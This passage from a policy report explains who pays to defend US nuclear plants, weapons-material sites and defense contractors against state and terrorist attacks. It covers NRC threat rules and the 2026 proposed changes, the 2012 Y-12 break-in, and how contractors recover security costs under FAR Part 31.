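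The rules appear to conflict over the foreign agents with rifles, but the owner needs guards who can stop any group of that strength anyway. The 1967 rule doesn't excuse the owner from defending against the stronger domestic group, because that group has no connection to a foreign enemy. But the owner has no duty to be able to beat it either. People often overlook this gap. The NRC still expects the guards to fight until help arrives, though with less chance of success.

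A limit based on the attackers' capability is easier to plan for than one based on who sent them. An owner can prepare for a given number of rifles and test a fence against explosives, but cannot know years ahead who will send the attackers. The drawback is that a state can deliberately stay within the limit. A foreign government that could send a battalion may instead send four people with rifles because its involvement would be easier to deny, and the owner then has to pay for the defense against a state.

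### A cyberattack by a foreign government

The two boundaries are hardest to reconcile for computers. Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants to disable the cooling pumps at an American reactor. It infects a maintenance contractor's laptop and waits for the contractor to connect it to the plant's digital controls.

Section 73.54 requires the owner to provide "high assurance" of adequate protection against cyberattacks, again up to and including the design basis threat. This duty covers computers involved in safety, security and emergency preparedness, along with any supporting systems whose failure would harm those functions. That would normally include the pump controls but not the payroll system. The owner must identify the covered systems, protect them in several layers and train both employees and contractors. It must also be able to detect an attack, limit the damage, correct the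 weakness and restore the system. These duties apply regardless of who wrote the malicious code, so the owner pays for checking the contractor's laptop.

Under the 1967 rule, by contrast, the infected laptop is an act of sabotage directed against the plant, and the owner need not take measures specifically against it if the government behind it counts as an enemy of the United States. This exemption makes no difference for ordinary malicious code, because the checks that catch the foreign service's code would also catch a criminal gang's or a resentful former employee's, which the owner must guard against anyway.

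Now suppose the service tampers with a control chip in the factory, years before the owner buys it, using a method available to only a few governments. Testing every chip for such tampering would serve almost entirely to defend against states. The 1967 rule seems to excuse the owner from this testing, but Section 73.54 seems to require it if the design basis threat includes such an attack. Nobody can tell from the public text whether it does, because the text lists "a cyber attack" without limiting the attacker's skill.

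The NRC reads the 1967 rule as mainly about attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. That leaves the case of the chip unsettled, because an intelligence service is not a military, but no ordinary terrorist could do what this one did.

The test of what private guards can reasonably defeat also gives little guidance on computer attacks. The law bars private owners from having anti-aircraft missiles, which gives the NRC a natural limit on what to require against physical attacks. No similar law prevents a utility from buying excellent computer security, but the utility lacks secret intelligence about the attacker's methods and the legal power to break into the attacker's computers. A sensible division would therefore have the owner pay to protect and restore its own systems while the government supplies warnings and pursues the attacker. Neither regulation makes that division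 explicit.

### Who finally pays

Reactor owners pay for the guards, the equipment and much of the regulator's work. They have no federal contract that reimburses most of these costs, and whether they can recover the money depends on how they sell their electricity.

Complete spending figures are scarce, partly because detailed ones could reveal the defenses. The Nuclear Energy Institute said in the mid-2000s that its members had spent more than $1 billion on additional security since September 2001. In 2007, the NRC argued against replacing private guards with federal ones. It estimated that the change would take more than 7,000 federal workers and might well cost the government more than $1 billion a year, or roughly $140,000 per worker. At that rate, the industry's 5,000 security staff would cost about $700 million a year, or $11 million per site. These costs are very rough estimates because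 the NRC's figure seems to have included training and new barriers as well as wages, and the agency was arguing against the change.

Owners also pay fees to the NRC, which by law recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. It charges an annual fee for each reactor, roughly $5 million in recent years, and bills by the hour for inspections and licensing work at a particular plant. The annual fee covers all kinds of regulation, including security. Congress has exempted the NRC's general homeland security work from the fees, so taxpayers fund that work, including some of the study of potential attackers.

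In much of the country, a utility has a local monopoly and a state commission sets its prices. The commission normally lets the utility charge customers for costs it incurred prudently, and the utility can easily defend a cost that a federal regulator imposed. Electricity rates include guards' wages as an operating expense. A new wall counts as an investment, which customers repay over many years, plus a profit for shareholders. The owner may still lose some money if costs rise between rate reviews.

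The amounts look small on a household bill. If a plant with two large reactors produces 16 million megawatt-hours a year and has to spend another $20 million a year on security, each megawatt-hour costs $1.25 more to produce. A family that uses ten megawatt-hours a year and gets a third of its power from the plant would pay about $4 more a year.

Other reactors sell into competitive markets, where the price generally depends on the most expensive power station needed at that hour, often one that burns gas. Extra guards at a reactor don't change the price of gas power, so the same $20 million comes out of the owner's profits. This gives the owner a stronger reason to do no more than the NRC requires. Customers can still end up paying if the plant becomes unprofitable. Its closure can raise prices, or the state may make electricity customers subsidize it, as New York and Illinois did in the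 2010s for reactors struggling to compete with cheap gas.

### The changes proposed in 2026

In June 2026 the NRC proposed to loosen many of its security requirements. The proposal followed a May 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the agency to rewrite its regulations and reduce "unnecessary burdens" in reactor security. It came four months after the NRC abandoned three other proposed rules, which, according to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026), were meant to improve security for spent fuel and an underground waste repository.

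The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would keep the design basis threat as the standard owners must meet but give them more freedom in how they meet it. For example, owners who can detect intruders in another way would no longer have to keep strips of land beside their fences clear to make intruders easier to see. It would also replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" in several places, including the cybersecurity rule. The NRC says the two phrases mean the same thing in practice and that its commissioners decided this in 2016. If so, the new wording alone should not save owners money, though it might make later demands for stronger protection harder to defend.

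A bigger change concerns "achievable target sets", the NRC's term for equipment that the design basis attackers could disable and whose loss would lead to a release above a set radiation dose. Some new reactors may have none, because their design would prevent such a release even if no guard or operator acted. Their owners would be exempt from most of the physical security rule, although requirements for cybersecurity and staff vetting would still apply where relevant. They would pay for protection once, in the plant's design, instead of every year in guards' wages. Existing plants would not have to change but could adopt the new options.

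The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily one discounts future savings. That is about $50 million a year, or less than $1 million for each of today's plant sites, and some of it would come from cheaper drug testing and less paperwork. In the NRC's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), chairman Ho Nieh defended the proposal, saying that the existing rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group and longtime critic of the NRC, argued in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the aim was simply to save owners money and that owners could dramatically weaken their defenses.

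The savings estimate does not resolve that dispute, because a cheap measure can still be important. The public comment period ended on July 27, 2026. If the NRC adopts the proposal, owners in competitive markets will keep most of what they save, while regulated utilities should eventually pass some of their savings on to customers through lower rates. In both cases, any added risk of a successful attack would fall mainly on the people who live near the plants.

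## What the government defends itself: larger attacks and weapons-grade material

A reactor owner is required only to have guards and barriers that can defeat the design basis threat. If a state sent a larger force or attacked from the air, the police, the military and other public agencies would be responsible for stopping it, although the NRC cannot tell any of them how much to do. The government does far more to protect weapons-grade nuclear material, which thieves could use to build a bomb. It owns most of the sites that hold this material and pays their guards through the federal budget.

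### Help from outside the fence

Local police would probably reach a plant under attack first, followed by state police and the FBI. The Department of Homeland Security coordinates the federal effort to prevent and respond to terrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service. The president or a governor could also send troops. Several governors posted National Guard soldiers at reactors after September 11, so governments will sometimes pay for this kind of protection. But the governors did so by choice, and only after attacks elsewhere.

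Police commitments are much looser than the owner's duties. Owners must document response agreements with police as far as practicable. The NRC conceded in *Law Enforcement Response in Power Reactor Physical Protection Programs* (2025), a proposed new reading of its security rules, that an owner cannot make the police maintain the capabilities described in these agreements, and that the NRC has no authority over the police either. It still expects state and federal authorities to use "whatever resources are necessary" in an attack of any size. They probably would, but that expectation gives little indication of how many officers would come, how well armed they would be or how soon they would arrive.

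The public knows very little about how quickly police would respond to an attack on a plant. NRC rules do not set a police response time, and owners keep their response plans confidential. The NRC's mock attacks test whether a plant's own guards can defeat the attackers without outside help. Plants also hold emergency exercises with state and local officials, and at least one in each eight-year cycle must simulate an attack on the site. These exercises mainly test communication and decisions about protecting the public, so they are weak evidence of how well a police tactical team would fight at a reactor site.

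Help that arrives after attackers disable the cooling equipment can still prevent a release of radiation, because the fuel takes time to overheat. The NRC's 2025 proposal relies on this delay. An owner would calculate a "security bounding time", which runs from the start of the attack until police have ended the attackers' interference and operators have finished the steps that protect the fuel. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the fuel would overheat six hours after the pumps stop. If police need three hours to clear the site and operators then need two more to connect a spare pump, the operators finish an hour before the fuel would overheat.

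The NRC had always read its rules to mean that owners must be able to defeat the design basis threat without police help. In *Crediting Options for Operator Actions and Law Enforcement Response* (2019), Doane, then the agency's senior staff official, recommended new ways of giving owners credit for police help in security inspections. The commissioners approved the new reading in June 2024.

The security proposal of June 2026 goes further. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would drop the minimum of ten armed responders at each plant and let owners rely partly or solely on police or other outside forces. Owners would need the commissioners' approval before relying solely on them. Plants would also run two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each guard would have to take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year.

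Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that other emergencies could delay police and that they lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. The NRC's reading of its rules largely leaves the concern about training unresolved, because police who form part of a plant's defense would not have to meet the standards that apply to its guards. The change could also shift costs to local taxpayers, because an owner who replaces guards with the county's tactical team saves on wages while taxpayers pay for the team, unless the owner agrees to reimburse them.

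The NRC planned to publish the final security rule on January 12, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated in September. The agency seems to be roughly on schedule. The timeline listed another rule under the same presidential order for early November, and *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported at the end of October that the NRC had finalized it.

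### Airliners: the government stops the plane, the owner limits the damage

The division of work between the government and plant owners is clearest for an attack by airliner. The NRC (2009) said in a press release that the federal government, not the plant operator, is responsible for preventing a large aircraft from hitting a reactor. It said it works with the FAA, which regulates aviation, and NORAD, the US-Canadian command that defends the continent's airspace.

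Public agencies screen passengers, put armed marshals on some flights and keep fighter jets on alert. Taxpayers fund most of this, and air travelers contribute through a fee on their tickets. Collective funding makes sense because hijackers who take a plane in Boston could fly it into any of a dozen reactors or a thousand office towers, so no single owner would gain enough from better airport screening to pay for it.

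The government's defense depends heavily on stopping hijackers before they take control of a plane. On September 11, NORAD's fighters did not reach any of the four airliners before they crashed. Fighters and controllers are better prepared now, but they may still have only minutes to respond if the plane is already near a reactor.

Owners are responsible for the response at the plant once a plane hits. Since 2002 they have had to pay for fire and explosion plans, which must cover firefighting, limiting damage to the fuel and reducing any release of radiation. Plants also need procedures for the minutes after a warning that a particular aircraft is a threat.

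Existing plants do not have to strengthen their buildings. The Union of Concerned Scientists asked the NRC to require a barrier of steel beams and cables around each plant, nicknamed "beamhenge". The NRC refused, reasoning that the fire and explosion plans already reduced the danger enough and that the military and other agencies handle active defense against aircraft. The refusal saved owners a large expense but left older plants, which were not designed with airliner attacks in mind, dependent on airport screening and on what their operators could do after a crash.

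New reactors have stricter rules. The NRC's *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009) requires the designer to study what a large commercial aircraft would do to the plant and to build in features that limit the harm. The designer must show that, with less reliance on quick action by operators, either the core stays cooled or the containment stays intact, and must show something similar for the spent fuel. The NRC first proposed to exempt designs it had already certified, but in February 2009 the commissioners voted 3–1 to make the rule cover those designs when someone applies to build one.

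In May 2007, before the final rule was issued, Westinghouse proposed lining both sides of the concrete shield building of its AP1000 reactor with steel plates. Georgia electricity customers are paying for the two AP1000s now running at the Vogtle plant. So the owner and its customers pay for a sturdier building, although the government is responsible for keeping an attacking plane away from it.

The aircraft rule was still in force in July 2026, according to the eCFR's *Aircraft impact assessment*. But under the NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026), issued in April, it will lapse on April 8, 2027, unless the agency extends it, which it can do for up to five years at a time. The NRC must first ask the public about the rule's costs and benefits, and it has promised a full analysis before removing the rule.

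The NRC gave several reasons for thinking the rule outdated. It had adopted the rule as an extra margin of safety beyond what the law requires. Airport security has improved since then, and hardened cockpits make a hijacking less likely. Other regulations still require owners to plan for large fires and explosions. The agency also left the aircraft requirement out of Part 53, its new licensing rules for advanced reactors, and instead requires applicants to carry out a broad risk assessment.

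Several commenters replied with the strong objection that firefighting plans govern what operators do after a crash and have no effect on how engineers design the building. The NRC agreed that the rules have slightly different aims but said the plans were the part needed for adequate protection.

The agency's cost argument is weaker than it looks. In 2009 it assumed that most new reactors would be large ones with massive containments, so owners would pay mainly for the study itself. Many current designs are smaller and may not have such a containment. Adding protection against an aircraft is more expensive for these designs, but largely because the buildings have less of it to begin with. The NRC acknowledges this and expects the new reactors' smaller size and built-in safety features to make up for at least part of the difference. Whether they do depends on the design, and the 2009 rule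 requires each designer to check.

Cockpit doors would also do nothing to stop a foreign government from attacking with its own aircraft or a missile. The aircraft rule never required owners to prepare for such attacks, and the 1967 rule excuses them from doing so. Still, a wall built to withstand an airliner would give some protection against either.

### Who pays for the gap, and who bears the loss

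Critics have long argued that under these arrangements nobody has a budget for stopping attacks just beyond the design basis threat. The NRC answers that the guards would resist attackers whatever their numbers, and that owners, police, the military and several federal agencies share the job of defending vital infrastructure.

The NRC is right that plants still have some defense against attacks beyond the design basis threat. A county tactical team can help save a reactor even if its budget includes nothing for that job. But the critics have the stronger argument about money, because local police don't automatically get funding for extra rifles, radios or training when they share the responsibility. In the 2000s the Department of Homeland Security ran a grant program, worth around $50 million a year, that helped local police plan and equip themselves to protect important sites, including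 nuclear plants. Congress stopped funding it after 2010, but the police's expected role at the plants did not shrink.

If an attack succeeded, people living nearby would seek compensation under the Price-Anderson Act. Each plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If that runs out, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, for a total of around $16 billion. Congress has promised to take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public for damage beyond that amount.

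The Act's exclusion for acts of war applies to the insurance, the owners' pool and Congress's promise. Household insurance is also unlikely to pay, since ordinary policies exclude both war and nuclear damage.

An attack by terrorists with no government behind them should be covered. Covert sabotage by a state is harder to classify, because the Act does not define "act of war" and a court might have to decide whether four foreign agents with explosives had committed one. Victims therefore have a better chance of being paid if the government cannot prove who sent the saboteurs.

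### Weapons-grade material and its two kinds of guardian

The government has gone much further in protecting Category I special nuclear material, the regulators' term for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in forms and amounts that could make a bomb. Thieves who got enough of it might be able to build a crude device and set it off in a city far from the site. Almost none of the harm would then fall on the owner's property, so the owner's losses are an especially poor guide to how much to spend on security.

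Most American sites with this material belong to the Department of Energy. They include Y-12 in Tennessee, which stores and processes uranium, and Pantex in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear warheads. Each is a government-owned, contractor-operated facility, which means the government owns the land, the buildings and the material, and a private company runs the site. The guards usually work for a contractor too, but Congress pays for them through annual appropriations.

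Two private plants hold the same class of material under NRC licenses. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, identified them in The Hill's *U.S. Nuclear Sites Lack Security, GAO Confirms* as Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, and a BWXT plant in Lynchburg, Virginia. Both make fuel for the navy's reactors, and together they had permission to store 50 metric tons of highly enriched uranium. BWXT now owns both.

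Their guards must meet tougher rules than guards at a power reactor. The Code of Federal Regulations requires each plant to have a tactical response team whose members can run a mile in eight and a half minutes. Every shift must hold an exercise at least every four months, and a third of the exercises must include mock attackers. The NRC observes one of these mock attacks each year. The guards must be able to engage the attackers and hold them back until outside help arrives, so even here the plan depends partly on public forces.

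GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) found that the Energy Department and the NRC had set different design basis threats for similar material. The Project On Government Oversight wrote that the private plants were preparing for about half as many attackers, armed with far less lethal weapons. GAO's public summary gives no numbers, because the details are classified.

| | Energy Department sites | Private fuel plants |
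|---|---|---|
| Owner of the site | Federal government | BWXT |
| Who sets the threat | Energy Department | NRC |
| Who employs the guards | Usually a contractor | The company or its contractor |
| Who pays for them | Taxpayers, through appropriations | The company, which recovers the cost in the price of the fuel |
| Automatic weapons in 2007 | Allowed under federal law | No equivalent federal power in effect, though state governments had granted extra powers |
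| Power to use deadly force to protect the material in 2007 | Set out in federal law | Less clear |

GAO traced the difference partly to intelligence. The Energy Department relied on the Postulated Threat, a 2003 assessment of likely attacks on nuclear weapons facilities and similar sites. The NRC helped prepare it but thought it did not apply to commercial plants. The NRC also applied the same private-guard test to the fuel plants as to reactors. The two agencies were sharing less classified information about how terrorists might misuse the material than they had before September 11.

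GAO concluded that the same material should have the same protection wherever it is, and recommended that both agencies protect it against a common threat. Both rejected the idea. In a letter to the congressman who had asked for the study, the NRC (2007) argued that the sites hold different quantities and forms of material, some more attractive to a thief than others. It also pointed out that the Postulated Threat was a Defense Department document and included a warning against using it as the only reason to change a security program.

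Uranium that thieves could carry off in a backpack and use almost directly does need more protection than uranium they would have to extract from something large. But the agencies could account for this with a single standard that sets the threat according to the material at both kinds of site. The difference in form does not explain why the abilities of a private guard force should limit the threat at one site and not at another, since a thief would not care who owns the site.

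GAO's comparison may make the government sites look better protected than they were. The Energy Department had issued its stricter threat standard in 2005, and two years later it was still carrying out plans to meet it. The legal differences also narrowed slowly. When GAO reported in 2007, the NRC expected to issue its automatic-weapons rule within a year or two, but it didn't finish the rule until 2023.

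### What taxpayers spend and what they get for it

In the mid-2020s Congress gave the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons sites, about $1 billion a year for physical security, with guards the largest expense. That averages about $125 million for each of the agency's eight main sites, though sites with weapons-grade material cost far more than those without. A rough estimate for guards at a reactor site in the 2000s was $11 million a year. These figures cover different things and different years, but defending weapons-grade material to the government's standard costs several times as much as defending a reactor.

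Taxpayers also pay for security at the two private plants, through the price of the navy's reactor fuel. The navy's reactor program is in effect the plants' only customer for fuel. It supplies uranium from government stocks and pays the company to turn it into fuel. Under federal contract cost rules, the price can include the cost of the guards and fences that the NRC requires, but the contract values BWXT announces do not show how much goes to security. Although the public pays for guards at both government and private sites, in 2007 the private plants had to prepare for a different and, according to their critics, much weaker attack than the government sites did.

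Owning a site gives the government control, including the power to move the material. GAO noted in 2007 that the Energy Department planned to gather its material into fewer and better-protected places. By 2012 the NNSA had removed the Category I material from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which has suburbs close by. A regulator can make a private company protect its uranium better, but would find it much harder to make the company send the uranium to another state.

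Ownership also lets the government decide who can enter. Workers who handle the material at an Energy Department site need a federal security clearance, and the department can remove a person or end a project without considering whether the operator will lose a customer. Workers at the private plants also need federal approval, so government and private sites differ less in this respect.

The department can also raise the standard by changing the operator's contract, without writing a new regulation. It does not have to consider what a private company can reasonably afford or what weapons a civilian may own. In 2016 Congress gave it the power to disable drones that threaten its nuclear sites, but did not give reactor owners the same power.

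This control has a weakness because the Energy Department both sets the threat its own sites must defend against and pays for the defense. At a private plant, a regulator sets the standard and someone else initially pays to meet it. Planning for a more serious threat takes money from the department's other programs, so it has a reason to set the threat too low or to meet the standard slowly.

### The break-in at Y-12

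Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the building where the country stores much of its highly enriched uranium. The building had cost $549 million and opened two years earlier. They painted slogans on the outside, splashed it with human blood and hit the wall with hammers before a guard confronted them. They did not get in, and they were unarmed and had no plan to steal anything.

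The Energy Department's inspector general reported in August that alarms had gone off as the intruders crossed the fences, but the guards were used to false alarms. A camera that could have shown the intruders had been broken for about six months. Guards who heard the hammering thought it was maintenance work. One contractor ran the site and maintained the cameras while another supplied the guards, and neither had treated the broken equipment as urgent. Federal officials at the site knew about the repair backlog but believed they couldn't step in because the department's policy was to let contractors manage themselves.

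Y-12 had more money, more heavily armed guards and stricter rules than any private plant, but it failed to stop three unarmed protesters, who were far weaker than any attackers in a design basis threat. It failed because money for guards does not ensure that anyone repairs a camera or takes an alarm seriously. The government owned the site and wrote both contracts, so it had the power to correct the problem beforehand.

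The uranium was probably still safe. The building's thick walls would have kept out people with hammers, and more guards would have come if the intruders had started to break through. But a team of saboteurs with explosives could have done far more damage in the same time. Y-12 stopped its nuclear work for about two weeks after the break-in, and the guard company lost its contract within months. The department then put the guards under the contractor that ran the rest of the site, so that one company would be responsible for both the alarms and the guards who respond to them.

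## How defense contractors recover the cost of security

Defense contractors can recover security costs more easily than reactor owners can. Both first pay for guards and alarms with their own money, but a contractor's main customer is often the government, and federal contract rules let the contractor include those costs in what it charges. How much it recovers depends largely on the kinds of contracts it holds.

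### The duty to protect classified information

Companies that handle classified information belong to the National Industrial Security Program, which President George H. W. Bush created by executive order in January 1993. Under Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, each company must appoint a security officer and someone to watch for disloyal insiders. It must also train its cleared staff, report suspicious contacts with foreigners, lock classified documents in approved containers and secure any computer that holds classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, inspects most of these companies.

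Each classified contract also comes with a DD Form 254, which sets out the contract's security requirements. According to a Department of the Army (2014) handbook, the form also lists which information is classified and at what level. A firm that only sends engineers to read documents at a military base needs much less protection at its own site than one that stores the documents itself.

These rules have no equivalent of the enemy-of-the-state rule. The program exists mainly to stop foreign intelligence services, so excusing contractors from defending against them would make little sense. But unlike the design basis threat, Part 117 largely prescribes security measures, so a contractor that follows every rule and still loses its drawings to a foreign spy has usually done what the government required.

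A company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it before it can join the program, according to a Department of Defense (2025) statement on the program's paperwork. The company must then sign a security agreement, DD Form 441, before it can receive its clearance. The department expected to process 3,291 of these forms a year and estimated that each would take a company 14 minutes, or about $23 of an executive's time. That estimate excludes the guards, locks and staff that the agreement commits the company to, which can cost millions of dollars.

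Under the Department of Defense (2020) version of the agreement, the contractor agrees to maintain the security controls in Part 117, including later revisions that the government considers necessary for national security. The agreement "does not obligate Government funds", and the government is not liable for any cost arising from it. The parties "may provide in other written contracts for security costs". The contractor can therefore charge the government only under a separate contract, which the agreement does not promise.

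A contractor may also have to keep protecting classified documents after its last classified contract ends, perhaps with no contract to charge for the cost. Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, but its terms still bind the contractor for as long as it holds classified information. The contractor can normally end this duty by returning or destroying the documents. A reactor owner has no similar option, because its plant needs guards for as long as there is fuel on the site.

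### From a guard's wages to a government payment

Part 31 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, sets the rules for charging costs. If a company that makes missile parts hires a guard for $80,000 a year, it has to go through several steps before the government pays any of that.

The cost must first be reasonable, which the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 31.2* (2026) defines as no more than a prudent person would spend in a competitive business. If an official challenges the guard's pay after an initial review, the contractor has to prove that it is reasonable.

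The Defense Contract Audit Agency checks contractors' costs for the Pentagon. *Chapter 54* of its audit guidance, archived in 2016, told auditors to compare the cost of a contractor's own guards with the price of an outside security company, which is often lower. If a contractor's own guard costs $80,000 and an outside company would supply an equally good one for $65,000, the contractor must justify the extra $15,000. It might show, for example, that its own guards stay longer and know which employees belong in which rooms.

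The prudence test is not well suited to defense against states, because most of the harm from stolen weapons designs falls on outsiders. Security that is worth its cost to the country could therefore look extravagant for a business. The regulation partly corrects for this by also considering the contractor's responsibilities to the government and the public. A written government requirement should settle most disputes over whether a cost is reasonable, but a contractor that goes well beyond the requirements takes a greater risk of not being reimbursed. Szeliga and Alvarado (2023), two lawyers, noted in their guide *Government Contracts Cost and Pricing* that departures from a contractor's established practice often lead to findings that a cost is unreasonable. Auditors may not use hindsight, however, so they cannot disallow a security cost merely because no attack occurred.

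The cost must also be allocable, meaning the contractor can assign it to a contract that caused it or benefits from it. If a guard is posted outside a room used for a single contract, the contractor can easily assign the guard's cost to that contract. A guard at the main gate protects all the company's work, so the contractor can divide the cost among its contracts. A contractor can also allocate the cost of something the business as a whole needs, even if nobody can trace that cost to a particular contract.

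Courts and contract appeals boards have interpreted "benefit" generously. Szeliga and Alvarado describe a shipbuilder that tried and failed to develop a commercial tanker submarine. It could allocate some of the expense to government contracts because success would have added to general knowledge of submarines. The cost of a gate that keeps unauthorized people away from missile parts should be easier to allocate.

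An allowable cost is one that the contractor may charge to the government. It must be reasonable and allocable, and it must comply with the applicable accounting rules, the terms of the contract and Part 31's limits on particular kinds of spending. Under those limits, a contractor generally cannot charge the government for a fine for mishandling secrets or for the cost of lobbying Congress for a security subsidy.

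Next, the contractor decides whether the cost is direct or indirect. A direct cost is charged entirely to one contract, while an indirect cost is divided among several by a formula. The contractor has to treat similar costs alike. It can't charge one contract directly for a workshop guard while treating the guards at similar workshops as an indirect cost, because the first contract would then pay for its own guard and part of the cost of the others.

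The contractor spreads indirect costs across its contracts by adding them into a pool and dividing the total by a measure of the company's work, called the allocation base, to get a rate. If the pool is $10 million of security costs and the base is $200 million of direct costs, the rate is 5%, and a contract with $40 million of direct costs is charged $2 million for security costs. Security costs are often part of a larger pool with other overheads such as rent and management, but the arithmetic is the same.

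During the year, the contractor bills a provisional rate on its cost-reimbursement contracts, under which the government pays its allowable costs, usually plus a fee. Within six months of the end of its financial year, the contractor submits its actual costs, and a senior manager certifies that they include nothing unallowable. The government can audit the figures before the two sides settle the final rate, and reaching a settlement may take a year or more. If the pool turns out to be $11 million, the rate rises from 5% to 5.5%, and the government owes the difference on those contracts.

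A contractor usually earns no extra profit by spending more on security. The law forbids fees set as a percentage of what the contractor spends, and many fees are fixed sums. A contractor that hires another guard recovers part or all of the wages, but its fee seldom rises.

The accounting rules behind these steps are changing. Large defense contractors must follow Cost Accounting Standards, which govern how they measure costs and divide them among contracts. Smith (2026) reported in *CAS Board Finalizes Rule Aligning 4 Cost Accounting Standards With GAAP* that the board in charge had withdrawn two standards and most of two others, effective August 7. One of the mostly withdrawn standards covers depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on buildings and equipment, so contractors can now rely more on ordinary accounting to calculate the yearly cost of a fence.

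The Defense Department aims to replace the special standards with generally accepted accounting principles, the rules US companies already use for their financial reports, according to a September memo covered in Federal News Network's *DoD moves to replace government-unique accounting standards with GAAP* (2026). David Berteau, a longtime specialist in defense contracting, called it a huge step but expected the change to take a long time to reach actual contracts. Ordinary accounting is designed to show investors how a whole company is doing and provides much less guidance on which customer should pay for a gate guard. If the special standards are dropped, Part 31's own rules on sharing costs will matter more.

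### The plant-protection rule after the 2025 overhaul

Part 31 has a specific rule for guards and fences, section 31.205-29, called "Plant protection costs". Under the wording the government adopted in its 2025 overhaul of the regulation, in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 31*, allowable plant-protection costs include:

- the wages, uniforms and equipment of people who protect the plant;
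- depreciation on long-lived protective assets, such as fences and alarm systems;
- necessary expenses to comply with military requirements.

The overhaul changed only how the sentence begins. The older text listed "costs of items such as" these and then called them allowable. Both versions give examples instead of a complete list, so a contractor can argue for other measures, such as a patrol boat or a drone detector. The rule does not mention computer security, but under Part 31 a cost's absence from the list does not determine whether it is allowable. Officials decide by looking at similar costs.

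The old wording was still in the official code in March 2026, but agencies had mostly stopped using it. *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), a September summary by the law firm Wiley, reported that virtually all federal agencies had adopted the overhaul's model text through formal exceptions to the code. By then the government had begun eight of the twelve rulemakings needed to make the new regulation permanent. Part 31 was not in the September round, so its wording could still change, although there is no sign of a plan to stop contractors from charging for guards.

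Depreciation slows cost recovery. A contractor that builds a $2 million security gate expected to last 20 years might charge $100,000 of it each year. But it must pay the full $2 million at the start, and Part 31 does not allow it to charge the interest on a loan. A separate allowance for capital tied up in buildings and equipment may cover some or all of that interest.

Part 31 mainly covers the cost of preventing losses, so it helps contractors less after a successful attack. Insurance premiums are usually allowable, but actual losses generally aren't unless the contract provides for them. If saboteurs burn down a contractor's uninsured workshop, the contractor will probably have to bear the loss.

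### How much comes back

For indirect security costs, the main calculation is short:

**Amount recovered at cost = security cost pool × share of the allocation base in cost-reimbursement contracts**

Suppose a contractor has a $10 million pool of security costs. Cost-reimbursement contracts make up 60% of its allocation base, fixed-price government contracts 20% and commercial work 20%. A fixed-price contract sets the price in advance, regardless of the contractor's actual costs.

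| Kind of work | Share of the base | Security cost | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-reimbursement contracts | 60% | $6 million | The government reimburses it at cost |
| Fixed-price government contracts | 20% | $2 million | The contractor recovers it only if its prices are high enough |
| Commercial work | 20% | $2 million | Commercial customers or the company's owners pay |

The government buys 80% of this firm's work but promises to repay only 60% of its security bill. The contractor can't increase that percentage by leaving commercial work out of the calculation. Once the contractor has an accepted allocation base, Part 31 forbids it to remove individual items, and every item that belongs in the base must bear its share of the cost.

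Partial reimbursement can be enough to get a firm to buy security that serves the public interest but isn't worth the full cost to the firm, provided that auditors agree the program is reasonable. In the earlier invented example, an owner turned down a $200 million security program that was worth only $100 million to it. The owner should accept if the government reimburses more than 50% of the cost. At 60%, for example, the owner would pay $80 million.

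The amount recovered also depends on how the contractor groups its costs. Suppose $4 million of the $10 million pays for locked rooms and document control that only the classified contracts need, and all of those contracts are cost-reimbursement. The contractor could put the $4 million in a separate pool and recover all of it, plus 60% of the remaining $6 million, for a total of $7.6 million. If the fixed-price contracts were the classified ones, the same pool would reduce the amount recovered at cost to $3.6 million. Part 31 requires contractors to group costs logically, based on which contracts benefit, so the contractor cannot just choose the grouping that recovers the most.

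The allocation base also affects how much of the security cost commercial products bear. Products that use expensive materials but little labor will bear more if the contractor spreads the cost by total direct cost than if it spreads it by hours worked. Either base may be defensible, but the contractor has to show that its method assigns the cost according to benefit, and has to use that method consistently.

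A contractor's share can also change even if the contractor does nothing differently. If the company in the example loses a cost-reimbursement contract worth $40 million of its $200 million base but still needs the same guards, the rate rises from 5% to 6.25%. The amount recovered at cost falls to $5 million, and fixed-price and commercial work must each cover $2.5 million instead of $2 million. If the company negotiated its fixed prices assuming a 5% rate, it is now $500,000 short on them. Part 31 does not let it charge a loss on one contract to another.

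The contractor in the original example might not recover the full $6 million, because cost-reimbursement contracts have limits too. Szeliga and Alvarado list clauses that cap the government's total payment, and some contractors agree to cap their own rates to win the work. If the rate were capped at 4%, the $120 million of cost-reimbursement work would yield only $4.8 million for security. The contractor would have to absorb the other $1.2 million, even if every dollar was reasonable and allocable.

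### When the government changes the requirements

Classified contracts normally include clause 52.204-2, "Security Requirements", which makes DD Form 441 and Part 117 part of the contract. The clause also gives contractors some protection if the rules change after they have agreed on a price. Textron Systems, a defense company, reproduces the conditions for this protection in *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement*, which adapts the clause for its own agreements. The government must have changed the security classification or security requirements after the date of the agreement, and the change must have raised or lowered security costs or affected another term.

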